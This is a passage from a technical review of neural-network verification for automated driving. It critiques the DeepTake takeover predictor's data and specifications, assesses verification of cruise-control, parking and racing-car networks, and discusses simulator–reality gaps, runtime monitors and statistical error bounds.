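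The results on the takeover predictor count regions, so a region around five readings counts as much as one around five hundred. Measuring the share of held-out readings that fall inside the regions would take little extra work. The held-out readings must come from drivers who are absent from the training data, since two readings taken a second apart from the same person are almost the same input. A team could leave out each of the 17 drivers in turn and repeat the analysis. It should also report the share separately for slow drivers, because if they are rare, the regions could cover 90% of all readings without covering any from slow drivers.

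Even high coverage would not show that the network is usually right, and test accuracy estimates that more directly. A proof adds protection against rare bad inputs close to good ones, for example where the network's output has a narrow spike that sampling would miss. How much this protection matters depends on how likely sensor noise is to produce such an input.

### Takeover time and a safe takeover

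Even a perfect prediction of takeover time may be of little use in predicting whether the driver will avoid a crash. In the DeepTake study, the driver took over by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel, which is possible before looking at the road.

Pakdamanian and colleagues cite earlier work by Louw and colleagues in which takeover time and takeover quality appeared to be independent. In their own study, they measured quality by how far the car moved sideways as the driver swerved around an obstacle. Slower drivers strayed further on average, but the effect of takeover-time class was not statistically significant. With 17 drivers, this is weak evidence that no effect exists. Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest that studies disagree because they give drivers different amounts of time to respond.

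*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of recorded everyday driving, draws on other research to argue that a faster takeover is not necessarily safer. A driver's mental load and understanding of the situation also affect what happens next, so one needs measures such as the hardest braking, the distance to the car ahead and the time to collision (how long until the cars would collide if neither changed speed). For example, a driver could take the wheel within one second but still create danger by braking hard in front of a lorry.

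An engineer could also verify DeepTake's separate network for takeover quality, but its accuracy is 83%, compared with 93% for takeover time. It may also lack important inputs. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that the distance a person had driven and their age were the two most influential factors in the minimum time to collision. Neither is among DeepTake's 21 features, and all the participants in its study were between 18 and 30.

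### Stronger specifications

Supporters of verification can reply that these objections count against local robustness, not against proofs. A verifier can check any property that someone can write as constraints. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets out separate criteria for properties including sensitivity, relevance and reachability.

Monotonicity is a promising candidate. It requires the output to move in only one direction as a given input rises. For a takeover predictor, a longer distraction should never shorten the predicted time:

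for all x and x′ that differ only in that x′ has the longer distraction, the class of x′ is at least as slow as the class of x.

To check this, the verifier runs two copies of the network with 20 of the 21 inputs in common. It searches for cases the property forbids, where a longer distraction changes the output from "slow" to "medium" or "fast", or from "medium" to "fast". Two copies of DeepTake have 90 hidden units, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network, although the search is harder if it covers every possible driver. The property needs no δ and no labelled data. It also constrains the network where nobody has collected data, which regions drawn around data points cannot do.

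Someone still has to check that the property is true of drivers. The review of takeover times broadly supports it, since secondary tasks, especially demanding ones, tend to lengthen takeover time. But DeepTake has no input for the length of a distraction. Its nearest input is how long the eyes rest on an area of interest, and Pakdamanian and colleagues list the phone, the tablet and the monitor as such areas. In their simulator, the monitor showed the road. A long look at the phone should delay a driver's takeover, while a long look at the monitor probably means that the driver is paying attention. An engineer who applied the property to this input without knowing what it measures could force the network to make wrong predictions about attentive drivers.

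The network that calls everyone "fast" also passes the monotonicity test, so the specification needs a second part. One option is to rule out the worst error by requiring that the network never answer "fast" for any input in some clearly dangerous set, such as a driver reading on a tablet at high speed. A network that calls everyone "slow" would pass both parts but would warn constantly. A third property, requiring "fast" for plainly attentive drivers, rules out that network too. A quick way to test any specification is to check whether a few useless networks satisfy it, and to strengthen it if one does.

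A hazard analysis can show which errors to ban by working backwards from the harm to the mistakes that could cause it. In the DeepTake study, the alarm sounded about 140 metres before the hazard, and participants had to stay below 47 mph, or about 76 km/h. At that speed, a driver who takes 6.1 seconds to respond, the top of the medium class, travels 128 metres first and has 12 metres left, but needs 44 to stop when braking at 5 m/s². At 40 km/h, the same driver has 72 metres left and needs about 12.

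The driver can still stop in time if

6.1v + v²/10 ≤ 140,

where v is the speed in metres per second. The limit is about 64 km/h. Below it, mistaking a medium driver for a fast one does little harm, and above it the same mistake could cause a crash unless the driver swerves. The ban on labelling medium drivers "fast" should therefore apply above 64 km/h, and the verifier can include that as a limit on the speed input. For the slowest class, which has no upper time limit, the ban should apply at every speed. When equations for the whole machine exist, a closed-loop proof like that of Prebet and colleagues can supply such limits more rigorously.

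Proofs of this kind need a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. Khlaaf and Ryan argue that such a statement is available only for systems that engineers could also have programmed in the traditional way. If so, verification works best where a neural network is least necessary. ACAS Xu is such a case, since its networks replaced a table.

Camera networks are at the other extreme. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) notes that formal requirements for such a network may be ill-posed, even though the safety requirement for the whole vehicle is usually fairly obvious. No formula defines which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained an additional component to recognise the input condition for a network from Audi that steers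 from camera images, so the proof depends on that component being correct.

A takeover predictor falls between these cases. Its inputs are named quantities with units, but no formula gives the correct takeover time for a particular gaze and pulse. Partial specifications still seem possible. Monotonicity requirements and bans rule out some answers that are certainly wrong, without defining the right answer for every driver.

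### Two attempts on driving networks

Demarchi and colleagues wrote properties of this kind for adaptive cruise control. They trained three ReLU networks to imitate a production controller, using a million random combinations of the car's speed, its speed relative to the car in front and the gap between them. They used their tool, NeVer2, to check the networks against three rules. Acceleration must stay between −3 and 1 m/s². The network must not accelerate when the car in front is too near, and it must not brake when that car is far away. The near and far rules include a tolerance, so they don't apply close to the safe distance.

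| Rule | No tolerance | Tolerance of 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration within limits | proved on all three | proved on all three |
| No acceleration when near | refuted on all three | proved on one |
| No braking when far | refuted on all three | proved on one |

Every check took less than a minute of processor time. The only rule that all three networks satisfied has little to do with safety, because a car that always accelerates at 1 m/s² also satisfies it and would eventually crash. Even with a tolerance of 20 metres, the near rule held for only one network, and the far rule held only for a different one.

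The proofs of those two rules are also less reassuring than they look. Demarchi and colleagues define the safe distance as the car's own speed times 1.5 seconds, plus 5 metres, but their published formulas for the rules use the relative speed instead. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and are 30 metres apart. By the definition, the car is 20 metres short of the 50-metre safe distance. But the relative speed is zero, so the formula gives only 5 metres. With the tolerance, any gap of 25 metres or more counts as "far", and the network must not brake. If NeVer2 checked the formula as printed, it proved that one of the networks will never brake in this dangerous situation.

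The near rule has the opposite fault. When the speeds are equal, it applies only if the gap is less than −15 metres, which is impossible, so it places no restriction on a car that follows too closely at a steady speed. A sound verifier cannot detect either mistake, but an engineer might by running the production controller on the counterexamples from the failed checks. If that controller also breaks the rule, the rule is probably wrong.

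In the second attempt, *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou to check a network that parks a simulated Audi using 61 lidar rays (laser distance measurements) and some signals from the vehicle. The network succeeds in 96% of parking attempts. They chose three situations with a risk of collision and defined two dangerous commands for each, such as strong acceleration to the left when a car is parked on that side. They confirmed that the network gives none of these six commands in the corresponding situations.

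This comes closer to a property from a hazard analysis, because it starts with a collision and identifies the commands that would cause it. But each situation was a single recorded input from a successful parking manoeuvre, and for a single input, running the network once gives the same answer as a proof. A verifier would be indispensable for ranges of inputs, which Bellotti and colleagues leave to future work. They also added random noise to the lidar signal, 1,000 times per test, and in one test the network gave the dangerous command in 11% of cases. This statistical result suggests that a proof over even a modest range of lidar errors would fail.

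The list of dangerous commands also has a gap. With a vehicle behind the car, it forbids reversing at a throttle between 0.05 and 0.5 and from 0.75 to the maximum of 1, so reversing at 0.6 would pass both checks. Bellotti and colleagues set these limits by trial in the simulator. Forbidding reversing at any throttle of 0.05 or more would have been simpler and safer.

Under heavy noise, the network often kept the car still, which gives the system time to ask the driver to take over. But a network that never moves the car would also satisfy all six properties. Bellotti and colleagues name liveness, the requirement that the system eventually does its job, as a topic for later research. They also describe a similar study by Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, who checked an aircraft collision-avoidance network in six schematic scenarios written as input constraints, with mixed results.

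### What would settle the question

The decisive experiment for a takeover predictor would compare takeovers inside and outside the verified regions. A team would fix the network, regions and specification in advance, then recruit new drivers and record minimum time to collision and hardest braking as well as takeover time. If takeovers inside the regions went no better than those outside, the proofs would be correct but irrelevant to safety. *Case Study* made a similar check for the racing car by comparing verification results with the car's behaviour in real runs.

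The comparison should include equally accurate predictions that have no proof, because accuracy alone could explain good outcomes in the verified regions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand takeovers in those regions goes badly, a team would also need to observe about 3,000 independent takeovers there with no bad outcomes. The DeepTake study had 765 takeovers in total, including false alarms.

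## What simulator data and simulator models leave untested

All 765 of those events took place in a driving simulator with a 30-inch monitor. A verifier cannot account for this because it analyses the trained weights, not the driving data used to produce them. If the training data cover only young drivers in good weather, a proof about the network is still valid, but the proved outputs may be wrong for other drivers or conditions. Similarly, a closed-loop proof may not hold for the real machine where it behaves differently from the plant model.

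### DeepTake's drivers and drives

Pakdamanian and colleagues recruited 20 people (11 women and 9 men), all aged 18 to 30, through their university. Each had at least a year of driving experience, and none had used an automated vehicle. The simulator consisted of a gaming steering wheel with pedals, a monitor about 90 cm from the wheel, and a tablet in place of a car's central screen.

Participants followed a lead car along a simulated four-lane rural highway, in sunny weather and with no ambient traffic. Each completed three drives with 15 events per drive. Of a participant's 45 events, 18 were correct alarms, 18 were false alarms, and 9 were hazards that the system failed to announce. The mixture was meant to keep people from trusting the system too much. As a result, 153 of the 765 events had no takeover request, although takeover time is defined as starting at the request.

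The researchers told participants that they were responsible for the car's safety at all times and had to stay attentive, which is closer to a driver's role at Level 2 than at Level 3. Drivers who believe they may ignore the road could well respond more slowly.

Three of the 20 participants are missing from the analysis because their sensor data were lost or had too many gaps. A production car would have to make predictions for such people too, and DeepTake's accuracy on them is unknown.

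The published distances to the hazard also cover a narrow range, from 98 to 131 metres. A verifier could prove that the network gives a single class for all distances in a range around 300 metres, but no recorded takeover shows which class would be correct there. The recorded distances seem too short. All features should come from the ten seconds before the alarm, which sounded about 140 metres from the hazard, so the distances should be about 140 metres or more. A different way of measuring distance might explain this. If not, some features may contain information from after the alarm, which a car would not have when it makes its prediction.

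Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that the simple set-up may have influenced how people behaved, and that real-world data often differ significantly from simulator data. They planned to test DeepTake on the road.

### Two million rows from 17 people

The DeepTake paper gives the size of the dataset as about two million observations. The figure comes from

256 readings per second × 10 seconds × 45 events × 17 people = 1,958,400.

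The rate of 256 rows per second matches the fastest sensor, which measured pulse and skin conductance. The simulator recorded the car's state only 20 times per second, so each reading repeats across about 13 rows. A participant's gender repeats across all of that person's rows. The 2,560 rows of one event share a single label because each event had only one takeover to time.

The 765 events are not independent either, since one person's takeovers tend to resemble each other. A standard formula estimates how many independent takeovers would carry the same information about the average:

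effective number = 765 / (1 + 44ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variation in takeover time that comes from differences between people. If ρ is 0.2, the 765 events are worth about 78 independent ones. If people differed from each other but never from themselves, ρ would be 1 and the number would be 17.

For rare kinds of driver, only the number of people counts. If a share p of the population behaves in some way, such as freezing when an alarm sounds, the chance that 17 randomly drawn people include nobody who does so is (1 − p)¹⁷. This chance falls to 5% when

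p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16.

A behaviour that none of the 17 people showed could still occur in up to about 16% of the population, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 people. This calculation assumes a random draw from the population of interest, so a sample aged 18 to 30 gives no limit for 60-year-old drivers.

Synthetic data cannot fill this gap. Because some classes were rare, Pakdamanian and colleagues used a technique called SMOTE, which creates new examples of a rare class on the straight line between two existing ones:

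new point = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ between 0 and 1.

This balances the classes and can help training. But if most of the slow takeovers came from three people, thousands of synthetic slow readings would still be based mostly on those three.

### Whether the test drivers were new to the network

DeepTake's accuracy of 93% would be much more convincing if none of the test drivers had appeared in the training data. Pakdamanian and colleagues divided the labelled data at random, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They also ran a ten-fold cross-validation on the training data, splitting it into ten parts and testing on each in turn. For the cross-validation, they checked that each person's data stayed in one part, but they describe no such check for the random split.

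What the 93% means depends on whether the main split had the same safeguard. There are several possibilities:

- If the split assigned single rows at random, 91% of the test rows (1 − 0.3²) would have an immediate neighbour in the training set, recorded four thousandths of a second away and with the same label. A network could score well by recognising the moment.
- If it kept each event whole but mixed events from the same person, the network could learn personal habits. The survey answers would help, because gender, rated workload and rated stress together could almost identify one of 17 people.
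- If it kept people apart, the accuracy would apply to new drivers, but the test set would contain only two or three of them.

The published results don't settle which of these happened. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, is usually very good at exploiting near-duplicate rows, yet the one in the DeepTake comparison reached only 44% on takeover time. That suggests near-duplicates did not leak into its test set, although the forest used a reduced set of features. But if there was no leak, it is surprising that a network with 45 hidden units reached 93% on the same task. The error rates for each class come from the cross-validation. If the cross-validation kept participants separate, those rates are the best available evidence that DeepTake works for people it was not trained on.

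If the two safeguards were never combined, the 93% figure applies to new moments in drives by people already in the training data, whereas a carmaker would need the figure for new drivers. Leaving out each driver in turn, as was done for the coverage of the verified regions, would provide that figure without any new data.

### Takeovers in real cars

Rangesh, Deo and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Alert Humans to Take-Over Controls*, collected data on takeovers in a moving car. They had 89 people each drive a Tesla Model S for about an hour under controlled traffic conditions. While the car's Autopilot was on, the drivers did other tasks, such as texting, reading or counting coins, until an alarm told them to take over. This produced 1,375 takeovers.

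The takeover times are not directly comparable with DeepTake's. In the Tesla, a takeover was complete only when the driver had eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal, and the hands usually came last. In the DeepTake study, the driver only had to press two buttons on the wheel. The same driver could therefore be classed as "low" by one definition and "medium" by the other.

Rangesh and colleagues predicted these times using a sequence-processing network fed with features from three cameras. Its predictions for the test set were off by 0.91 seconds on average, an error that would move many drivers across DeepTake's boundary at 2.6 seconds. The average error was 0.98 seconds with 75% of the training data and 0.94 with 90%. They conclude that more data would bring little further improvement. The error did fall fairly steadily as data was added, but the gain was small, and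 random variation between training runs could account for much of it.

Test participants can fake behaviour even in a real car. Drivers with their eyes closed took over quickly because they were only pretending to be asleep.

*Safe Control Transitions*, by Greer, Deo and colleagues, describes the same data collection in more detail, so it is not independent confirmation. The Teslas travelled at 30 mph (48 km/h) on a test track in Iowa, with no surrounding traffic. Longer takeover times were associated with slightly larger changes in speed afterwards, but did not correlate with how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. Greer and colleagues call the link inconclusive, partly because some drivers braked to a halt.

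They also recorded about ten hours of driving in slow traffic on real freeways, with three drivers and a safety passenger. The passenger triggered 295 alarms, and the drivers responded by looking up and putting their hands on the wheel. But the car never handed over control, because that would have been unsafe.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers more dangerous takeovers, all of them simulated. Participants sat in the cockpit of a production car in front of a curved screen, a setup the paper calls "vehicle-in-the-loop". The 41 participants were 20 to 35 years old, with a mean age of 23. At a simulated 100 km/h, they had to brake and change lanes to avoid a work zone, 4 to 10 seconds after the alarm.

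The published figures imply about 349 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or 27%. In one collision that Sun and colleagues analyse closely, the driver braked about one second after the alarm, which DeepTake would class as a low takeover time. Just over nine seconds later, the car collided with another approaching from behind in the next lane. DeepTake's training data cannot contain a crash of this kind, because it was collected with no traffic in the next lane.

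| Study | Setting | Drivers | Events | Traffic | A behaviour seen in no driver could still occur in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakdamanian and colleagues | desktop simulator | 17 | 765 | lead car only | 16% |
| Sun and colleagues | cockpit simulator | 41 | 1,312 | simulated | 7% |
| Rangesh and colleagues | Tesla, test track | 89 | 1,375 | controlled | 3% |
| Greer and colleagues, freeway part | automated car, real freeway | 3 | 295 alarms, no handover | real | 63% |

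The last column uses the same formula as before and again assumes random sampling, which is doubtful for the two simulator studies in particular.

None of these studies combines a real car, real traffic and a real hazard, because researchers have to remove more of the danger as the setting becomes more realistic. The collisions that a takeover predictor should help prevent appear only in the simulator data, while the real-car data come from drivers who had nothing to avoid. Retraining DeepTake on the Tesla data would correct for the artificial steering wheel and screen but leave the network with no examples of an emergency.

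### Simulator times and road times

Comparing simulator and road driving within one study is more informative than comparing separate studies with different alarms and definitions. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared control transitions by one group of drivers in a simulator with those by another group driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on the road. The distributions of transition times correlated strongly, both for handing control to the car and for taking it back. This is good evidence that simulators are useful for studying takeovers.

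The correlation between simulator and road times is weaker evidence for a network with fixed time limits. If every driver took exactly twice as long on the road as in the simulator, the correlation would be perfect, but a driver who needed two seconds in the simulator would need four on the road and move from DeepTake's low class to its medium class. The road drivers were also monitoring the car rather than reading or using a phone, so the comparison doesn't show whether distraction has the same effect in both settings.

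The amount of warning also affects how drivers take over. In a simulator experiment, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers under no time pressure took substantially longer to resume control than the literature reported, and that a secondary task made responses slower and more variable. DeepTake's alarm came roughly 13 seconds before the hazard, depending on speed. A network trained on takeovers with that much warning may make wrong predictions about the same driver when only four seconds remain, and a proof that its prediction is stable would not detect the error.

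### The highway proof and its simulator

Engineers also use simulators in place of the real machine, both to train controllers and to test them. The highway-driving proof by Prebet and colleagues shows how much a simulator can differ from the written description of the same problem. They started from a public case study that provided a specification and a simulator called highway-env. They proved in differential dynamic logic that a car whose controller stays within certain limits never hits the car ahead in its lane. When they tried to connect the proof to networks trained in the simulator, they found several mismatches.

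The first concerned the command "brake", which always slows a moving car in the specification. In the simulator's default configuration, the command lowers a target speed by one step, and a second controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. The proof therefore did not apply to the networks supplied with the case study, so Prebet and colleagues trained new ones that control acceleration directly.

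Their first network, which had two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives. That result alone supports a crash rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, for drives like those the simulator generates. The verifier then found 14,917 input regions where the network's action broke the limits. Simulated drives from one point in each region produced 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking.

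The 1,000 drives did not produce these crashes because the simulator appears to start from only a small part of the possible situations. Its other cars also follow a model built to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard. When Prebet and colleagues made the car in front perform an emergency stop and limited the controlled car to its weakest permitted braking, the same network crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives.

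They trained a second, much smaller network with cars that often braked in an emergency.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ReLUs | 2 × 256 | 2 × 16 |
| Crashes in 1,000 drives behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Cars in the verified scenario | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from those regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from those regions, braking traffic | 3,593 | 8,713 |

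The columns are not strictly comparable, because the second verification covered more cars and assumed full braking power. Still, better training data removed every crash from an ordinary test, but the verifier found thousands of other crashes.

Some of the new crashes should have been impossible. In 181 cases with default traffic and 40 with braking traffic, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, although the proof guarantees that braking is safe. The cause was the simulator's arithmetic. It moves cars in small time steps and treats the speed as constant within each step. In the simplest version of this method, a car braking from speed v at a rate B travels

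v²/(2B) + v·Δt/2

before it stops, where Δt is the length of a step. The second term is pure error. At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², the true distance is 40 metres, but with ten steps per second the simulated car needs 41. If the gap is 40.5 metres, it hits a stationary obstacle that a real car would miss. With 100 steps per second, the error shrinks to 10 centimetres. Nearly all the crashes caused by the network itself remained when Prebet and colleagues used finer steps.

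The researchers treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong throughout, and they admit that this will not always be justified. The mismatch between the two does not show which, if either, is accurate. Comparing either with a real road would require road measurements, which this study did not include.

### The racing car in a real hallway

*Case Study* did include measurements. A small model racing car used lidar distances to steer through a hallway with a right-angled turn. The networks used tanh, a smooth function, instead of ReLU. The property to be proved was that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, starting from anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide. The verifier split the strip into 0.5 cm pieces and tried smaller ones when the proof failed.

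Verification succeeded for 10 of the 12 networks that used 21 lidar rays. The researchers then ran all 12 in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modeled one. They did ten runs per network with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than the verified one.

| Verification result | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
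|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 (91%) | 52 of 70 (74%) |
| Proved only with smaller pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 (87%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

With the surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 90% of runs, and the two networks without a proof did at least as well. The proofs therefore did not distinguish safer networks from less safe ones in this setting, although the researchers take the 90% result as a strong correlation between verification and safe behaviour. The result mainly shows that the model described the covered hallway fairly well.

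The difference appears when the surfaces are exposed. Networks that were easy to verify performed better in conditions outside the model, perhaps because their steering changes less in response to small changes in the input. The training algorithm could also explain the difference. Six of the seven easy networks were trained with TD3, and TD3 networks were safe in 83% of the exposed runs. The seventh was trained with DDPG, an older algorithm, and was safe in only two runs out of ten.

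Lidar faults caused the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. The model does not include this fault, so the proofs do not cover it. The faults were common enough to cause the remaining crashes even when most of the shiny surfaces were covered. For rays that did return properly, more than 90% of the measurements were within 5 cm of the model's prediction.

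The researchers reproduced the problem in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the turn. Four networks then stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real exposed hallway, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. The ranking from the corrected simulator roughly matched the real one, but the researchers learned what the original model was missing only by testing a real car.

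### Wider models and run-time monitors

The model used in closed-loop verification can be widened to include sensor faults, but it will cover only the faults that somebody has thought of. The racing-car model, for example, could allow any five of the 21 rays to disappear, which gives 20,349 combinations at each moment. Verification would then probably show that the car can crash, because it already crashes in some simulations with missing rays. The researchers tried to train a network that could handle these faults, using varied starting positions and added measurement noise, but did not succeed.

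Another response is to check the model's assumptions while the machine runs. ModelPlex, the tool that turns a control envelope into a formula, can generate two kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks each of the network's actions against that formula and replaces any that fail. A model monitor checks whether the world is behaving as the proof assumes. Suppose the model limits the car ahead to braking at 8 m/s². If that car is travelling at 20 m/s, its speed a tenth of a second later must be at least 19.2 m/s. A reading of 19.0 m/s means that either the car braked harder than the model allows or the sensor is wrong.

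Prebet and colleagues tested two controller monitors in the highway simulator. One replaces unsafe actions with a fallback, and the other picks the safe action that the network ranks highest. They report no crashes with either monitor in 1,000 drives, in default traffic or behind a braking car. In default traffic, the second monitor did not reduce the network's driving score.

The model monitor did much worse. The simulator departed from the model so often that a strict check would have switched off the protection in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the check to test only whether the car could still stay safe from its current state. They also had to loosen the speed limits in one check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. On a real car, engineers would also have to choose between a monitor that raises constant alarms and one that ignores some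 violations.

A model monitor also detects a violation only after it has happened. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops from 20 m/s in 20 metres instead of 25. A following car that had kept exactly the minimum gap would be up to 5 metres short of the room it needs to stop, even if it braked immediately.

The important assumptions about drivers are probabilities, so no single observation can show that they are wrong. If a controller assumes that 2% of drivers respond slowly and the true figure is 4%, detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 400 takeovers. A driver who gets two takeover requests a week would take almost four years to reach that number, although a manufacturer could collect enough data within days by pooling it from thousands of cars. Pooled data would reveal a general shift but could hide one driver who is always slow.

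Sun and colleagues model the individual driver more closely. Their system starts once the driver has taken control and keeps 20 candidate descriptions of the driver, each with its own reaction delay, perceptual errors and sensitivity to approaching objects. It simulates them all, favours those that best match the last half second of driving, and predicts the next three seconds. In 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, it gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5% of cases, compared with 41.5% for a driver model that did not adapt.

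However, this test included only takeovers with a collision, so it cannot measure how often the system raises false alarms. A program that always predicts a crash would have scored 100%. The method's prediction also comes too late to help decide whether a driver is ready for a takeover request.

### Statistical bounds on the model's error

Engineers could also measure the model's error and include it in the proof. *Case Study* suggests worst-case bounds for the car's motion but does not compute any. In a simple version, engineers would record the difference between the car's predicted and actual position many times, take the largest difference, and enlarge every computed set of states by that amount.

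As with bad takeovers, about 3,000 independent measurements would be enough to limit larger errors to one in a thousand. But the racing car takes ten lidar readings a second, or 70 in a seven-second run, so a failure rate of 0.1% per reading could add up to 7% per run. It is safer to record the largest error in each run and count runs instead of readings. Then 59 runs support a bound that holds for 95% of future runs, and 299 support one that holds for 99%. Ten runs without a crash, the best result any of the 12 networks achieved, are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26%.

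These bounds apply only while conditions stay the same. Measurements taken in the hallway with its shiny surfaces covered would have given a small error and a reassuring proof, but uncovering those surfaces would have invalidated both. The guarantee also becomes probabilistic, so an engineer can no longer claim that the property holds for every run.

### A paired test in the simulator and on a track

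For a takeover predictor, the most useful next experiment would measure the same people in a simulator and in a real car on a closed track, with the same tasks, alarms and definition of takeover time. A soft obstacle could serve as the hazard with little danger. If the difference in takeover time between the two settings had a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds across people, 60 people would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.4 seconds. The sample should include older drivers and people whose pulse or gaze is hard to measure.

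The team could again fix the network and its verified regions in advance, then check how often the proved label matches the time measured on the track. If the labels were right in the simulator and wrong on the track, the proofs would be sound but of little use in a car. The team could extend the comparison to real traffic by using alarms without a handover, like those on the California freeways, at least for how quickly drivers look up and reach for the wheel.

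The corresponding test for a closed-loop proof is to drive the real machine and check every recorded movement and sensor reading against the model. About 300 independent runs without a violation would support the claim that fewer than 1% of runs violate the model. The runs have to sample the operational design domain, including its shiny walls, so a manufacturer that extends the domain to new roads or weather would have to collect new runs there.
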